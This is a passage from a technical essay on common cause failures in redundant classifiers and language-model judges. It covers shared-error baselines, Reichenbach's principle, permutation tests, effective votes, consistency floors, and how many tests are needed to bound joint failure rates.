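| Even spread, as in Goel and colleagues | Every wrong option is equally likely | Makes models look more alike if one wrong option is tempting |
| Each model's habits, as in Ding | Each model chooses some options more often than others | Hides a habit that both models learned from the same source |
| Popularity on each question, as in Tieman and Markou | Some wrong answers are more popular than others | Hides a misconception that most models share |

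Suppose 38 digit classifiers all learned from the annotator's mislabelled fours, and every one reads a closed-top four as a 9. For any pair, a baseline estimated from the other models would predict that two wrong answers to such an image match, leaving no excess agreement. The pair's score would still reflect that both models fail on the same images, but their shared answer of 9 would look like chance, although the annotator's mistake caused it.

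In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied cases where a single model answers the same question many times and its most common answer is wrong. They tried to reproduce the level of agreement among the model's answers with two baselines. One spread the wrong answers evenly, and the other used the model's preferences on the same question in other runs.

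For models in the GPT-4.1 family, the even spread reproduced 34% to 55% of the agreement. The model's own preferences reproduced 81% to 93% of it on multiple-choice science questions and 59% to 78% on competition mathematics. For five open-weight models, their own preferences reproduced almost all of the agreement.

A baseline that includes a network's preferences can thus account for almost all the agreement, even though the same network produced every answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not show whether those preferences come from a shared bias in training. Separate models may likewise favor an answer because the question makes it tempting or because they learned it from the same source, and the answer's popularity alone does not show which.

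## Deciding whether a shared error has a shared cause

When two classifiers both read a 4 as a 9, an engineer might reason as follows:

1. The two models gave the same wrong answer.
2. Models that err independently rarely do that.
3. Therefore, a single cause made both of them fail.

Both premises can be true and the conclusion false, because rare coincidences are bound to happen over enough inputs, a principle statisticians sometimes call the law of truly large numbers. Two of the digit classifiers from the earlier example, each wrong on 1% of images, would give the same wrong label by coincidence on about 11 images in a million. At a sorting centre that reads ten million digits a day, this would happen about 110 times a day. MathWorld's *Law of Truly Large Numbers* cites an estimate that close to 100,000 one-in-a-million events should happen in the United States each year.

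The argument also leaves out how common shared causes are. In the earlier comparison, with a β of 5%, shared causes produced 500 matching errors per million images. For two classifiers, independent errors add only about 10, so shared causes account for about 98% of matching errors. If β were 0.01%, shared causes would produce one match per million images and coincidence about 11, so shared causes would account for only about 8% of matches. The argument's premises are the same in both cases, but its conclusion would usually be wrong in the second.

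Even if 98% of such matches have a shared cause, about one in 50 is still a coincidence, and the calculation doesn't show which. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine language models on a panel were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. That is strong evidence that something links the models' errors, but it doesn't show that all 51 had the same cause.

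### Reichenbach's common cause principle

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach worked out when a correlation points to a common cause in *The Direction of Time*, which appeared in 1956. Suppose that events A and B happen together more often than they would if they were independent, and that neither causes the other. Under Reichenbach's principle, they must then have an earlier common cause, C, that meets four conditions (the vertical bar means "given"):

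- P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) · P(B | C)
- P(A and B | not C) = P(A | not C) · P(B | not C)
- P(A | C) > P(A | not C)
- P(B | C) > P(B | not C)

The first two conditions mean that C *screens off* A from B. Once we know whether C happened, learning about A no longer helps predict B. This is conditional independence, as in the example of the smudged digits. The last two conditions mean that C makes both A and B more likely.

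Reichenbach's example was a travelling theatre troupe whose two lead actors often fall ill on the same night because they eat at the same restaurants. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020), the food is tainted on 10% of nights. Each actor has an 80% chance of falling ill on those nights and a 10% chance on others. Both are therefore ill on 7.3% of nights, compared with the 2.9% expected if their illnesses were independent.

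When both actors are ill on the same night, there is about an 88% chance that they ate tainted food and a 12% chance that they fell ill separately. The principle therefore justifies looking for a common cause of the overall pattern, but not concluding that this cause was at work on a particular night. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* adds that the conditions alone set no upper limit on the probability that the cause was absent.

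Philosophers have also proposed exceptions to the principle. Nancy Cartwright imagined a factory process that makes a useful chemical with a probability of 80% and releases a pollutant exactly when it succeeds. If the process is truly random, knowing that it ran does not screen off the chemical from the pollutant, because they appear together 80% of the time instead of the 64% expected if they were independent. Clark Glymour objected that no such factory exists. Measurements on entangled particles are a more serious challenge, but they have little bearing on classifiers.

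Another objection is easier to answer in practice. In *Venetian sea levels, british bread prices* (2001), Elliott Sober pointed out that two quantities that both rise over time will be correlated even if nothing connects them. One reply, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the common cause principle doesn't apply to yearly figures because they are not independent draws from a stable distribution. Deployed classifiers can show the same pattern. If one model's camera slowly gets dirtier while the other's training data goes out of date, both will make more errors in December than in January, so their errors will be correlated over the year without a shared cause. Comparing errors within a single week would remove most of that correlation.

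### What screening off can and cannot find

Two classifiers' errors pass Reichenbach's test too easily, because the image screens off the errors whether both models learned from mislabelled fours or have unrelated weaknesses. A trained classifier always gives the same answer to the same image, so once the exact image and each model's response to it are known, one model's error adds no information about the other's.

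A broader description of the input is more informative. If two models' errors are correlated over all digits but independent among closed-top fours and among all other digits, closed tops probably help explain the correlation. But the models could have learned from the same wrong labels, or from separate datasets that each contained few closed-top fours. Screening off can identify the kind of input that triggers the errors without revealing the defect or how it reached both models.

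In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, 15 models each answered the same estimation questions about 350 times. With the question and the run held fixed, errors in different answers from the same model were almost uncorrelated (−0.01 to 0.03). Differences between questions, however, accounted for a median of 91% of the variation in error. The paper acknowledges that this result doesn't identify the cause.

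When the researchers held only the question fixed, the correlation for one model rose to 0.65. Some runs had used a different version of the prompt, and each run's prompt affected all its answers. The prompt was a second common cause, so holding the question fixed was not enough to make the errors independent.

Three other mistakes are possible:

- **Treating a sign of the cause as the cause.** A third model's low confidence might screen off two models' errors because it indicates that an image is smudged, but it doesn't make them fail.
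- **Looking for correlation from a constant cause.** If a shared software bug makes each model misread an extra 1% of images at random, it causes many errors but does not make them correlated. A cause produces correlation only if it is present for some inputs and absent for others.
- **Holding fixed a shared effect of the errors or of their separate causes.** Suppose an incident log contains only images that at least one of two models misread. If the first model was right on a logged image, the second must have been wrong, so independent errors look negatively correlated in the log.

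Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, describe two secret agents whose opinions have separate causes with a shared effect. Each agent watches a different suspect, and the suspects will meet only if both leave home at noon. The agents' opinions about whether the meeting will happen are independent. But someone who learns that there was no meeting and that the first agent expected one can infer that the first suspect probably left home. The second suspect therefore probably stayed in, and the second agent probably expected no meeting.

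### The counterfactual test

Engineers can learn more by changing a suspected cause than by observing correlations. The test has four steps:

1. Name a suspected root cause and the coupling factor that would carry it to both models.
2. Remove or change the cause in the first model's channel, leaving everything else as it was.
3. Present the same input and see whether the joint error persists.
4. Restore the first channel and repeat the test on the second.

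The fourth step guards against mistaking two separate causes for a shared one. In an earlier example, one model misread a 4 because of its closed top and another misread it because of its thick strokes. Adding closed-top fours to each model's training data would correct the first model but not the second. An engineer who changed only the first model would see the joint error disappear and might wrongly conclude that a lack of closed-top fours had caused both errors. The evidence for a shared cause is much stronger if the same change corrects each model separately.

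Retraining also changes a network's random starting values, so an error may disappear by chance. Engineers can allow for this by training several networks with the change and several without it. If 18 of 20 networks trained on the original labels misread the 4, but only 2 of 20 trained on the corrected labels do, the original labels are the likely cause.

A negative result is harder to interpret. If a shared dataset contains mislabelled closed-top fours and too few examples of thick strokes, either defect might be enough to make the models fail. Correcting only one would then leave both models wrong, even though the dataset caused the error.

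Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, applied a test of this kind to language models. If several models lack the same piece of knowledge, the questions that need it should tend to be right or wrong together. To see whether this explained the patterns in the models' results, Ali gave 24 models 500 multiple-choice questions four times, moving the options one letter along each time. Errors caused by missing knowledge should stay on the same questions after the options move, whereas a preference for a letter should keep drawing models to that letter whichever option it labels.

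After overall ability, the strongest pattern in the results followed the letter of the right answer. When a question's right answer moved from B to C, its results became similar to those for questions whose answers had been at C in the original order. The correlation with those questions was 0.60 to 0.64, compared with −0.06 to 0.16 with the question's own results before the move. The strength of the pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered A 81% of the time in the original order, so the apparent gap in knowledge shared by many models was largely due to its habit of choosing A.

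Ali also asked individual models the same questions many times. When each answer had its own random seed (the number that starts a model's sampling), the test detected no links between errors on different questions in any of 12 runs. Links appeared when all the questions in one pass shared a seed or a set of worked examples. Here the coupling factor was part of the testing procedure, and changing the procedure removed it.

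### Six hard cases

The following table applies the test to six causes of matching errors:

| Case | Change to make in each channel separately | Likely result | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur from a shared camera | Give the model its own camera | Each model reads the digit correctly | Common cause failure |
| A digit readable as 3 or 8 | Retrain or replace the model | The answer may change, but not reliably to the right one | Disputed |
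| Wrong labels in a shared dataset | Correct the labels and retrain | Each model reads the digit correctly | Common cause failure |
| An adversarial patch | Cover the patch in the model's copy of the image | Each model classifies the object correctly | Common cause failure |
| A human misconception in separate datasets | Remove the false statements and retrain | Each model answers correctly | Common cause failure |
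| Two models guessing | Change the random seed or reorder the options | The answer changes without becoming reliably right | Depends on why they are guessing |

When two models misread a blurred image, the classification of their shared error depends on where the blur comes from. If fog obscures a road sign, separate cameras won't help, because two cameras side by side will record the same fog. The fog causes both errors, since the models would read the sign correctly on a clear day. But the channels are linked only by looking at the same sign, which they have to do.

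If a handwritten digit could be a 3 or an 8, no camera or training method can determine from the pixels which one the writer meant. Software specifications can be ambiguous too. Ron and colleagues note that Bishop identified ambiguities and omissions in a shared specification as important sources of faults common to several versions of a program. Engineers can rewrite an ambiguous specification, and the versions should then agree on the right answer. Resolving an ambiguous digit may require another source of information, such as the name of the town beside a postcode.

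An adversarial patch is a printed pattern, often a sticker, that makes a classifier misidentify the object it is on. Covering the patch shows that it is the root cause of a shared error, but not why it fooled both models. They may have learned similar decision boundaries from the same data, in which case training one of them differently could prevent the shared error. Or an attacker with access to both models may have designed the patch to fool each one. That single act would then cause both failures even if the models had nothing in common except the image.

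Two models can learn the same misconception without training on any of the same documents. Suppose two companies train models on separate collections of text that both contain the myth that people use only 10% of their brains. Checking the datasets for overlap would not reveal the shared cause, which is that people believed the myth and wrote about it. Similarly, English words that begin with *f* often have Spanish counterparts that begin with *p*, such as *father* and *padre*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this correlation to the languages' common ancestor, although they have developed largely separately since.

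When models guess, it helps to ask separately why both were wrong and why their answers matched. Two models that choose at random from four options will both be wrong 9 times in 16, and their wrong answers will match in a third of those cases. If the models lack the relevant knowledge for unrelated reasons, the match is spurious agreement. If both are guessing because the prompt left out a document, their joint failure has a shared cause, although the match is still due to chance. If both tend to guess A, reordering the options will reveal this tendency but not where each model acquired it.

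### Is a difficult input a common cause?

The fog and the ambiguous digit raise the more general question of whether an input's difficulty counts as a common cause, and people disagree about the answer. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, systems fail together because some inputs have a high value of the difficulty function, θ(x).

Safety engineers have no agreed definition of common cause failure that would settle whether it includes models failing together because an input is difficult. The technical note *On the definition of common-cause failures* (1995) reported that the term meant "different things to different people". It proposed that common cause failures in nuclear risk assessments are dependent failures whose causes the analysts have not explicitly modelled. By that definition, joint failures due to difficulty would count unless the analysis already modelled difficulty explicitly.

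Dietrich and Spiekermann's work also supports a broad view. They count anything that influences more than one opinion as a common cause, including the evidence and even the weather during a trial. For example, a false negative on a pregnancy test can mislead a whole team of doctors who never discuss the case. To work out how often a majority is right, Dietrich and Spiekermann hold fixed the *problem*, meaning the facts of the matter and all these common causes. As a group grows, its majority's accuracy approaches the share of problems that each member is more likely to get right than wrong. This limit is similar to Eckhardt and Lee's.

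A passenger in a car that misreads a sign faces the same danger whether the models shared a dataset or the sign was hard to read. A failure estimate that leaves out input difficulty would make the models' vote look safer than it is. Hard inputs also resemble causes that engineers already accept. Fog affects two classifiers much as heat affects the two identical devices in the NRC's example.

One argument for a narrower view is that redundant channels performing the same task must usually respond to the same situation. If sharing a situation counted as a coupling factor, every redundant system would have one that its designer could not remove, and the term would no longer help anyone find a defect.

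Explaining failures by difficulty can also be circular. A high θ(x) means only that systems tend to fail on input x, and it doesn't explain why. Two models may fail on a difficult image for different reasons, which wouldn't meet the NRC's requirement of a single shared cause. Under the broadest definition, spurious agreement between classifiers would hardly exist. Even the coincidence on the 4 with a closed top and thick strokes would count as a common cause failure, because that image is difficult for both models.

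The narrow view also has a weakness, because it makes the classification depend on how well someone investigated. A joint failure with no identified cause could be classified as a coincidence today and as a common cause failure next year, when an engineer finds the wrong labels that caused it, even though the failure itself has not changed.

Engineers can resolve much of the disagreement by keeping two counts. An estimate of how often the system fails should include every joint failure that affects the vote, whatever its cause. A list of common cause failures should include only those with an identifiable root cause and coupling factor. A smeared lens, a missing document or a set of wrong labels is enough to qualify, but the difficulty of the input alone is not. Fog is a borderline case, because a radar might work in it when a second camera could not.

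### Giving a doubtful event a weight

Investigators often can't tell whether two failures had a shared cause. Nuclear analysts therefore give the hypothesis of a shared cause a weight between 0 and 1, called the *shared cause factor* (c), and use it to split the event between common cause and independent failures.

They record the result in an *impact vector*. For two components, its three entries are the number of events in which neither component failed, exactly one failed, and both failed. If the cause was certainly shared, there was one event in which both failed, or [0, 0, 1]. If the causes were certainly separate, there were two events with one failure each, or [0, 2, 0]. Weighting these two possibilities gives:

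c · [0, 0, 1] + (1 − c) · [0, 2, 0] = [0, 2(1 − c), c]

Suppose two classifiers both read a 4 as a 9, and an engineer gives a shared cause a weight of 0.8. The impact vector is [0, 0.4, 0.8], which adds 0.4 to the count of single failures and 0.8 to the count of double failures. The total number of component failures is still two, because 0.4 + 2 × 0.8 = 2. Analysts may also reduce the weight if the failures happened some time apart, but this doesn't arise when two classifiers read the same image.

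The same method can be applied to the two convolutional networks that Doran and Reif tested, which misread 42 and 39 images and gave the same wrong digit on 24. Doran and Reif didn't investigate the cause of each error, but suppose an engineer did so and reached these judgements:

| Finding | Images | Weight (c) | Added to double failures | Added to single failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same correction to the training data fixes each network | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
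| The digit is badly written, and no other cause is apparent | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 10 |
| Each network needs a different correction | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 9 |
| Total | 24 | | 14.5 | 19 |

The networks also made 33 errors that were not part of a match (18 by one and 15 by the other), which brings the number of single failures to 52. Because β is a share of component failures, not of events, each double failure counts twice:

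β = 2 × 14.5 / (52 + 2 × 14.5) ≈ 36%

That is well below the earlier figure of about 60%, which treated all 24 matches as common cause failures. β depends heavily on the weight given to the badly written digits. It would be 48% with a weight of 1, which reflects the broad view of difficulty, and 23% with a weight of 0, which reflects the narrow view.

These weights are judgements. Calculating them from an assumed β, as in the example at the start of this section, doesn't avoid this, because any estimate of β based on those weights would partly reflect the assumed value.

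Splitting events also creates a problem that is more serious for classifiers than for valves. With a β of 36%, the beta factor model predicts that both networks will be wrong on about 15 images in 10,000, but they gave the same wrong digit on 24. The method moved the equivalent of 9.5 joint failures into the independent count, so the model predicts that those errors will almost never coincide again. But badly written digits will keep arriving, and both networks will misread many of them. The measured 24 is therefore a better guide to how often the pair will fail. The weights help estimate how many of those failures the engineer could prevent by correcting a shared cause.

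## Statistical tests for dependence between models, and their limits

Investigating joint errors one at a time is slow and worth doing only if there are more of them than coincidence would produce. Engineers who have the correct answers can check this by counting. Without those answers they can learn much less, because some joint errors can't be detected from the models' outputs alone.

### Counting joint errors and shuffling them

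The test begins with a count of how often each model was right and wrong. In the earlier example of smudged digits, 1,000 of 10,000 images are smudged, and each of two models misreads 10% of those and none of the rest. The expected counts are:

| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First model right | 9,810 | 90 |
| First model wrong | 90 | 10 |

Independent errors would coincide on only about one image instead of 10.

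A *permutation test* measures how easily chance could produce such a gap:

1. List each model's results, right or wrong, in the order of the images.
2. Shuffle each list separately. This breaks any link between the models but leaves their error rates unchanged.
3. Count the joint errors in the shuffled lists.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and find how often the shuffled count is at least as high as the real one.

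For these two models, fewer than one shuffle in ten million would produce 10 or more joint errors, so the errors are clearly dependent. But the dependence comes entirely from the smudges. An engineer can confirm this by shuffling the results for smudged and clear images separately, which preserves each model's error rate on both kinds of image. The shuffled lists then contain 10 joint errors on average, the same as the real lists, so the test no longer shows any dependence.

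A significant result therefore shows that the models' errors are dependent, after allowing for the differences in difficulty that the shuffling preserved. It does not identify the cause, because mislabelled training data, a common base model and a kind of difficulty that the test did not account for can all produce the same counts. Significance also does not measure how serious the dependence is, because with enough inputs even a negligible correlation becomes significant.

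### Nine judges and about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli ran a test of this kind on nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct. By that standard, the models were wrong on 28% to 36% of pairs.

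All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, far more than independent errors would produce. On 29 of those pairs, they all gave the same wrong label. They were unanimous on 319 pairs in total, so a unanimous answer was wrong about 9% of the time.

To control for difficulty, Kohli sorted the pairs into three equal groups by how much the human annotators disagreed, then shuffled each model's errors within each group. The observed correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.391. Across 10,000 shuffles the average was 0.060, and no shuffle reached 0.391.

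Kohli also converted the correlation into an *effective number of votes*, using a formula that comes from survey statistics. This is the number of independent voters whose average would vary as little as the average of the k real ones. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives it for right-or-wrong votes, assuming that every voter has the same error rate, p, and every pair has the same error correlation, ρ:

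1. Each vote has a variance of p(1−p), and each pair of votes has a covariance of ρp(1−p).
2. The average of k votes therefore has a variance of p(1−p) · (1 + (k−1)ρ) / k.
3. The average of n independent votes has a variance of p(1−p)/n.

Setting the two variances equal gives:

n = k / (1 + (k−1)ρ)

With nine judges and a ρ of 0.391, the number of effective votes, n, is about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise n above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. If the difficulty captured by Kohli's three groups had been the only source of correlation between the models, ρ would have been 0.060 and the panel would have had about six effective votes.

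The figure hardly changed when Kohli reworded the prompt or reversed the order of the labels. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.9. The figure ranged from 2.0 to 2.5 on three other tests, including one in which the models chose the better of two chatbot responses.

Choosing models from different companies did not reduce the dependence between them. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different families, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the most accurate model from each of the seven families, the panel had 1.93 effective votes, compared with 2.09 for an average group of seven.

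### What the effective number of votes leaves out

The formula describes how much an average varies, not how often a majority is wrong. In both of Chen's groups of models, every pair has a correlation of 0, so the formula gives each group three effective votes. Yet a 2-out-of-3 vote can be wrong three times as often in one group as in the other. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the formula applies to averages of standardised errors, and that it translates directly to raw errors only if all the judges' errors have the same variance.

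A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports that a panel of 21 judge configurations had only about 2.6 effective votes but outperformed every individual judge. Kohli's panel, however, beat its best member by 0.2 percentage points on the main test and did worse than that member on the other three.

A low number of effective votes also does not imply a shared cause. For comparison, Kohli estimated the effective votes of a human panel by drawing ten labels at random from the hundred that people had given each sentence pair, and got about 5.8. Labels drawn this way share only the sentences they describe, so the fall from 10 to 5.8 reflects only that some pairs are harder than others.

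### How much of the dependence is difficulty?

Kohli simulated how the majority would have voted if the nine models had erred independently within each of the three groups. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time, and the real one 72%. Kohli estimated that difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall.

Three groups are probably too few, because any difference in difficulty within a group counts as dependence between the models. When Kohli used ten groups, the share that difficulty explained doubled to 13.5%.

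Human disagreement is also a doubtful measure of what is difficult for a language model. The correlation between human and model disagreement across pairs was only 0.30. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the panel still had only 2.7 effective votes. Kohli concludes that the models were not simply reacting to ambiguous sentences. But a sentence that is clear to people can be hard for every language model, and the test would count that as unexplained dependence.

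The 51 pairs that every model got wrong are evidence for both views. On 22 of them, fewer than half of the annotators had chosen the supposedly correct label, so many people made the same "error" as the models. But on 26 of the 51, the panel wrongly chose "contradiction", although contradictions made up only 16.5% of the test. That looks more like a shared tendency than general difficulty.

Another approach is to estimate difficulty from the models' own results. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) does this with *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty. The paper covers 72 models on the Helm leaderboard and 451 on HuggingFace, which Kim and colleagues had also studied, and measures how much correlation remains after accounting for ability and difficulty. Most of the correlation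 that earlier studies had found disappeared, and for some pairs of models it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

That could mean the models failed together mostly because some questions were hard. But a second experiment shows that the method can also hide shared errors. When Jo and colleagues estimated difficulty using only OpenAI's models, those models' errors seemed almost unrelated. As they added models from other companies, correlations appeared among the OpenAI models' errors. If every model in a sample makes the same mistake, the method classifies the question as hard and no longer counts the mistake as shared.

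They also prove that for any pattern of joint errors, some description of the questions makes the models' errors independent, just as two classifiers' errors are independent once the exact image is known. A detailed enough account of difficulty can therefore explain away any dependence, including dependence from mislabelled training data.

Before running the test, engineers therefore have to decide how much difficulty to allow for and justify that choice. Kohli's three groups probably allow for too little, and difficulty estimated from the models under test may allow for too much, so using both gives a range. Jo and colleagues recommend comparing several baselines and investigating when the results differ. Their own investigation found that the HuggingFace models formed two clusters, which matched who had developed the models better than which subjects they were good at, a pattern that difficulty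 alone would not produce.

### What contradictions reveal without an answer key

A deployed system has no answer key, and labelling its inputs may be too expensive. The test by Gorbett and colleagues described earlier can still find some shared errors, by looking for pairs of contradictory claims where two models each accept both claims. The share of pairs where this happens is called the *consistency floor* because the true rate of shared errors on false claims can be higher but not lower.

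Suppose two models judge 100 pairs, each with one true and one false claim, and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of the 10, both also accept the true claim, so the floor is 6%. In the other 4, both accept the false claim and reject the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a *shared flip*. Nobody can detect a shared flip without knowing which claim is true, because two models that judged both claims correctly would also accept one and reject the other.

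For the same reason, no method can certify more shared errors than the floor does unless it uses labels or further assumptions. The share of pairs in which both models accept the same claim gives an upper bound on the rate of shared errors. In the experiments, the median upper bound for yes-or-no answers ranged from 71% to 94% across datasets. The actual rate was between 2% and 33%, so the bound was too loose to be useful.

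The models had between 1.7 billion and 405 billion parameters. Gorbett and colleagues tested the models' own answers as well as the judgements read from their internal activity, which came from simple trained classifiers called *probes*. The table gives the percentage of shared errors that the floor certified:

| | Short factual statements | Questions about a passage | Whether one text implies another | Film reviews |
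|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models' answers | 98% | 74% | 71% | 85% |
| Answers corrected for a bias towards "yes" | 78% | 33% | 30% | 45% |
| Probes | 77% | 5% | 21% | 34% |

The first row is high because many of the models answered "yes" too readily and so often accepted both contradictory claims in a pair. Correcting this bias removed many of the contradictions. The probes, which were trained on both claims in each pair, were even more consistent, and 73% of their shared errors on questions about a passage were shared flips. A low floor can therefore mean that two models share few errors or that they are consistently wrong.

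On the three datasets other than the short factual statements, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models' corrected answers accepted were false. The floor certified only 2% to 11%.

Pairing models from different families did little to reduce shared errors, even when Gorbett and colleagues excluded two models that may have made the mixed pairs look worse. Both were less accurate than average, and each was the only model from its family among the five studied. Without them, mixing families lowered the rate of shared errors by only about one percentage point with one type of probe and not at all with the other. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so measuring a pair is far more informative than knowing who built its models.

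Other methods estimate error rates from how often several models agree. They typically assume that the models err independently for a given correct answer, so they tend to count a shared error as a correct answer. Gorbett and colleagues used one such method, the Dawid–Skene estimator, to calculate a ceiling on shared errors. On film reviews, the actual rate of shared errors exceeded this ceiling for about two-thirds of the model pairs.

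### Why disagreement cannot reveal an error that everyone shares

Many systems use language models to score answers, and their developers often treat disagreement between the scores as a warning sign. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. Suppose three judges score two answers out of ten:

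| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | True quality in case 1 | True quality in case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 8 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Answer B | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 7 |

In case 1, the judges' errors cancel out and their average scores are exactly right. In case 2, they all overrate A and underrate B, perhaps because A is longer, and they all prefer the worse answer. The scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation from the scores alone can distinguish the cases. Each judge's errors also average zero in both cases, so knowing that the judges are right on average would not help.

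The general proof follows the same steps. Each score is the answer's true quality plus the judge's error and any constant bias that judge has. For each answer, we can add any amount to the true quality and subtract the same amount from every judge's error. This changes the error that the judges share but leaves the scores and the differences between them the same.

The same reasoning applies to classifiers. If three models all output 9, their record is the same whether the digit was a 9 or a 4. The consistency floor avoids this limit only because it uses the additional fact that exactly one claim in each pair is true.

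Discussion between models can make disagreement even less informative. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, agents running the same model estimated quantities, then revised their answers after seeing one another's. Three rounds of debate reduced the spread of their answers by 93% but changed their shared error by less than 1%.

Afrin and Shihab conclude that detecting a shared error requires an outside reference or further assumptions. But the reference can also be wrong. If it rates an answer two points too low, every judge appears to have rated that answer two points too high, which looks exactly like a shared error. Measuring the judges against two references can remove this effect if the references make unrelated mistakes, but such references may be hard to find. When Afrin and Shihab used two language models as references, the correlation between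 the models' rankings was 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one of the models was a poor guide to quality on the open-ended prompts.

### Asking the same question in different ways

Simply rerunning a language model does little to check an answer when there is no answer key. In the estimation study, teams of 30 agents running one model had only about 1.1 effective votes, and averaging their first answers typically reduced a single agent's error by 1.7%. The reduction would have been at least 74% if the agents' errors on each question had been independent and equally likely to be too high or too low.

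Changing the form of a question is more useful than repeating it. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, drew charts from known data and redrew each one in eight styles, which left the right answer unchanged. They asked three image-reading models 1,050 questions each. Taking the most common answer (or the median, for numbers) over the eight drawings gave the right result 62% to 70% of the time, compared with 56% to 64% for asking eight times about a single drawing.

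Agreement across the drawings was also a fairly good sign that an answer was right. Given two questions, one that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the model's answers would agree more on the one it got right about 86% to 91% of the time.

Redrawing works because some errors, called *slips*, depend on incidental details such as the position of a label. *Fixed errors* survive every change that leaves the meaning intact. Khanbayov and Kurban show why checking for agreement reveals only slips. If a model's wrong answers always split evenly between two alternatives, neither can account for more than half of its answers over many drawings, so any answer that does must be right. But if the model always misreads a chart in the same way, its answers will agree completely and still be wrong.

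Rewarding agreement can make a model less accurate. When Khanbayov and Kurban trained one of the models on its own most common answers, it became more consistent on chart types they had left out of training, but its accuracy on those charts fell by 10 to 27 percentage points across five runs.

The choice of changes also matters, because switching the software that drew the charts altered the models' answers far more than any other change in style. An engineer who varied only the fonts and colours would have mistaken many slips for fixed errors.

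Fixed errors are common in text too. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance exam questions and questions about financial tables. They altered the questions in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing or translating them and reordering the options. Of 2,014 wrong answers, 60% were highly consistent across the variants, and 78% of those were identical in every variant.

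Highly consistent answers were still more reliable, with about 6% wrong compared with about 34% of less consistent ones. But 90% of answers were highly consistent, so a filter that accepted every highly consistent answer would have let most of the errors through.

The researchers also compared the two models on 4,264 cases. Both were consistently wrong on 159, whereas independent errors would have produced about 45. The excess suggests that the models' consistent errors are dependent, but the statistical test overstates the evidence. The 4,264 cases are variations on a much smaller number of questions, so one misleading question could account for several of the 159. The estimate of 45 also doesn't account for some questions being harder than others.

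Two models' errors may have separate causes even when both errors persist after the input is reworded. In an earlier example, one classifier misread a 4 because of its closed top and another because of its thick strokes. Shifting or slightly rotating the image might correct neither error, so both would appear stable despite having unrelated causes.

Engineers can learn more by recording which changes correct each model's error. If opening the top of the 4 corrects one classifier and thinning its strokes corrects the other, the errors have different triggers and probably different causes. If opening the top corrects both, the errors have the same trigger. That is a good reason to look for a shared cause but, as with screening off, it doesn't prove there is one.

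### How many tests a low failure rate requires

All these methods rely on counting errors, and accurate models rarely fail together. Suppose an engineer tests two classifiers on 10,000 labelled images, and each is wrong on 1% of them. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on the same image once on average. If a weak correlation raised that average to two, a test at the usual 5% significance level would detect the difference only about one time in seven. A non-significant result is therefore poor evidence that the models are independent.

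Engineers may instead want to show directly that the joint failure rate is low. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no joint failures in n independent tests is (1−p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1−p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1−p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1−p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 tests without a joint failure, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the joint failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. That bound is still three times the rate expected from two independent classifiers with error rates of 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million requires about three million labelled inputs with no joint failures. If one joint failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of inputs, and the requirement rises to about 4.7 million inputs.

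Even a good system would probably fail this test. A pair with a true joint failure rate of exactly one in a million would average three joint failures in three million inputs and would have only a 5% chance of producing none. The pair would need a true rate nearly 60 times lower to have a 95% chance of passing.

Labelling only the images on which two classifiers agree saves little work. Those images are enough for counting matching errors, because classifiers that give different labels cannot be making the same mistake. But two classifiers with error rates of 1% agree on at least 98% of images, and someone has to check all of those.

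The labels also have to be extremely accurate. Knight and Leveson could run a million tests because a reference program supplied the answers, but people usually have to label images. If they mislabel one image in 1,000, these errors will create about 3,000 apparent joint failures among three million images. Someone would have to recheck each one before the test could show anything about a rate of one in a million.

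Finally, the 3/n rule assumes that the tests are independent. Three million frames of video from 10,000 car journeys are not independent, because a classifier that misreads a sign in one frame will often misread it in the next. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes a standard correction, the *design effect*, which is approximately 1 + c(B−1) for groups of B inputs whose results have a correlation of c within each group. With 300 frames per journey and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is about 31. The three million frames are then equivalent to roughly 97,000 independent images, which support a bound of about 31 in a million.

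## What each kind of failure requires of the design and the safety argument

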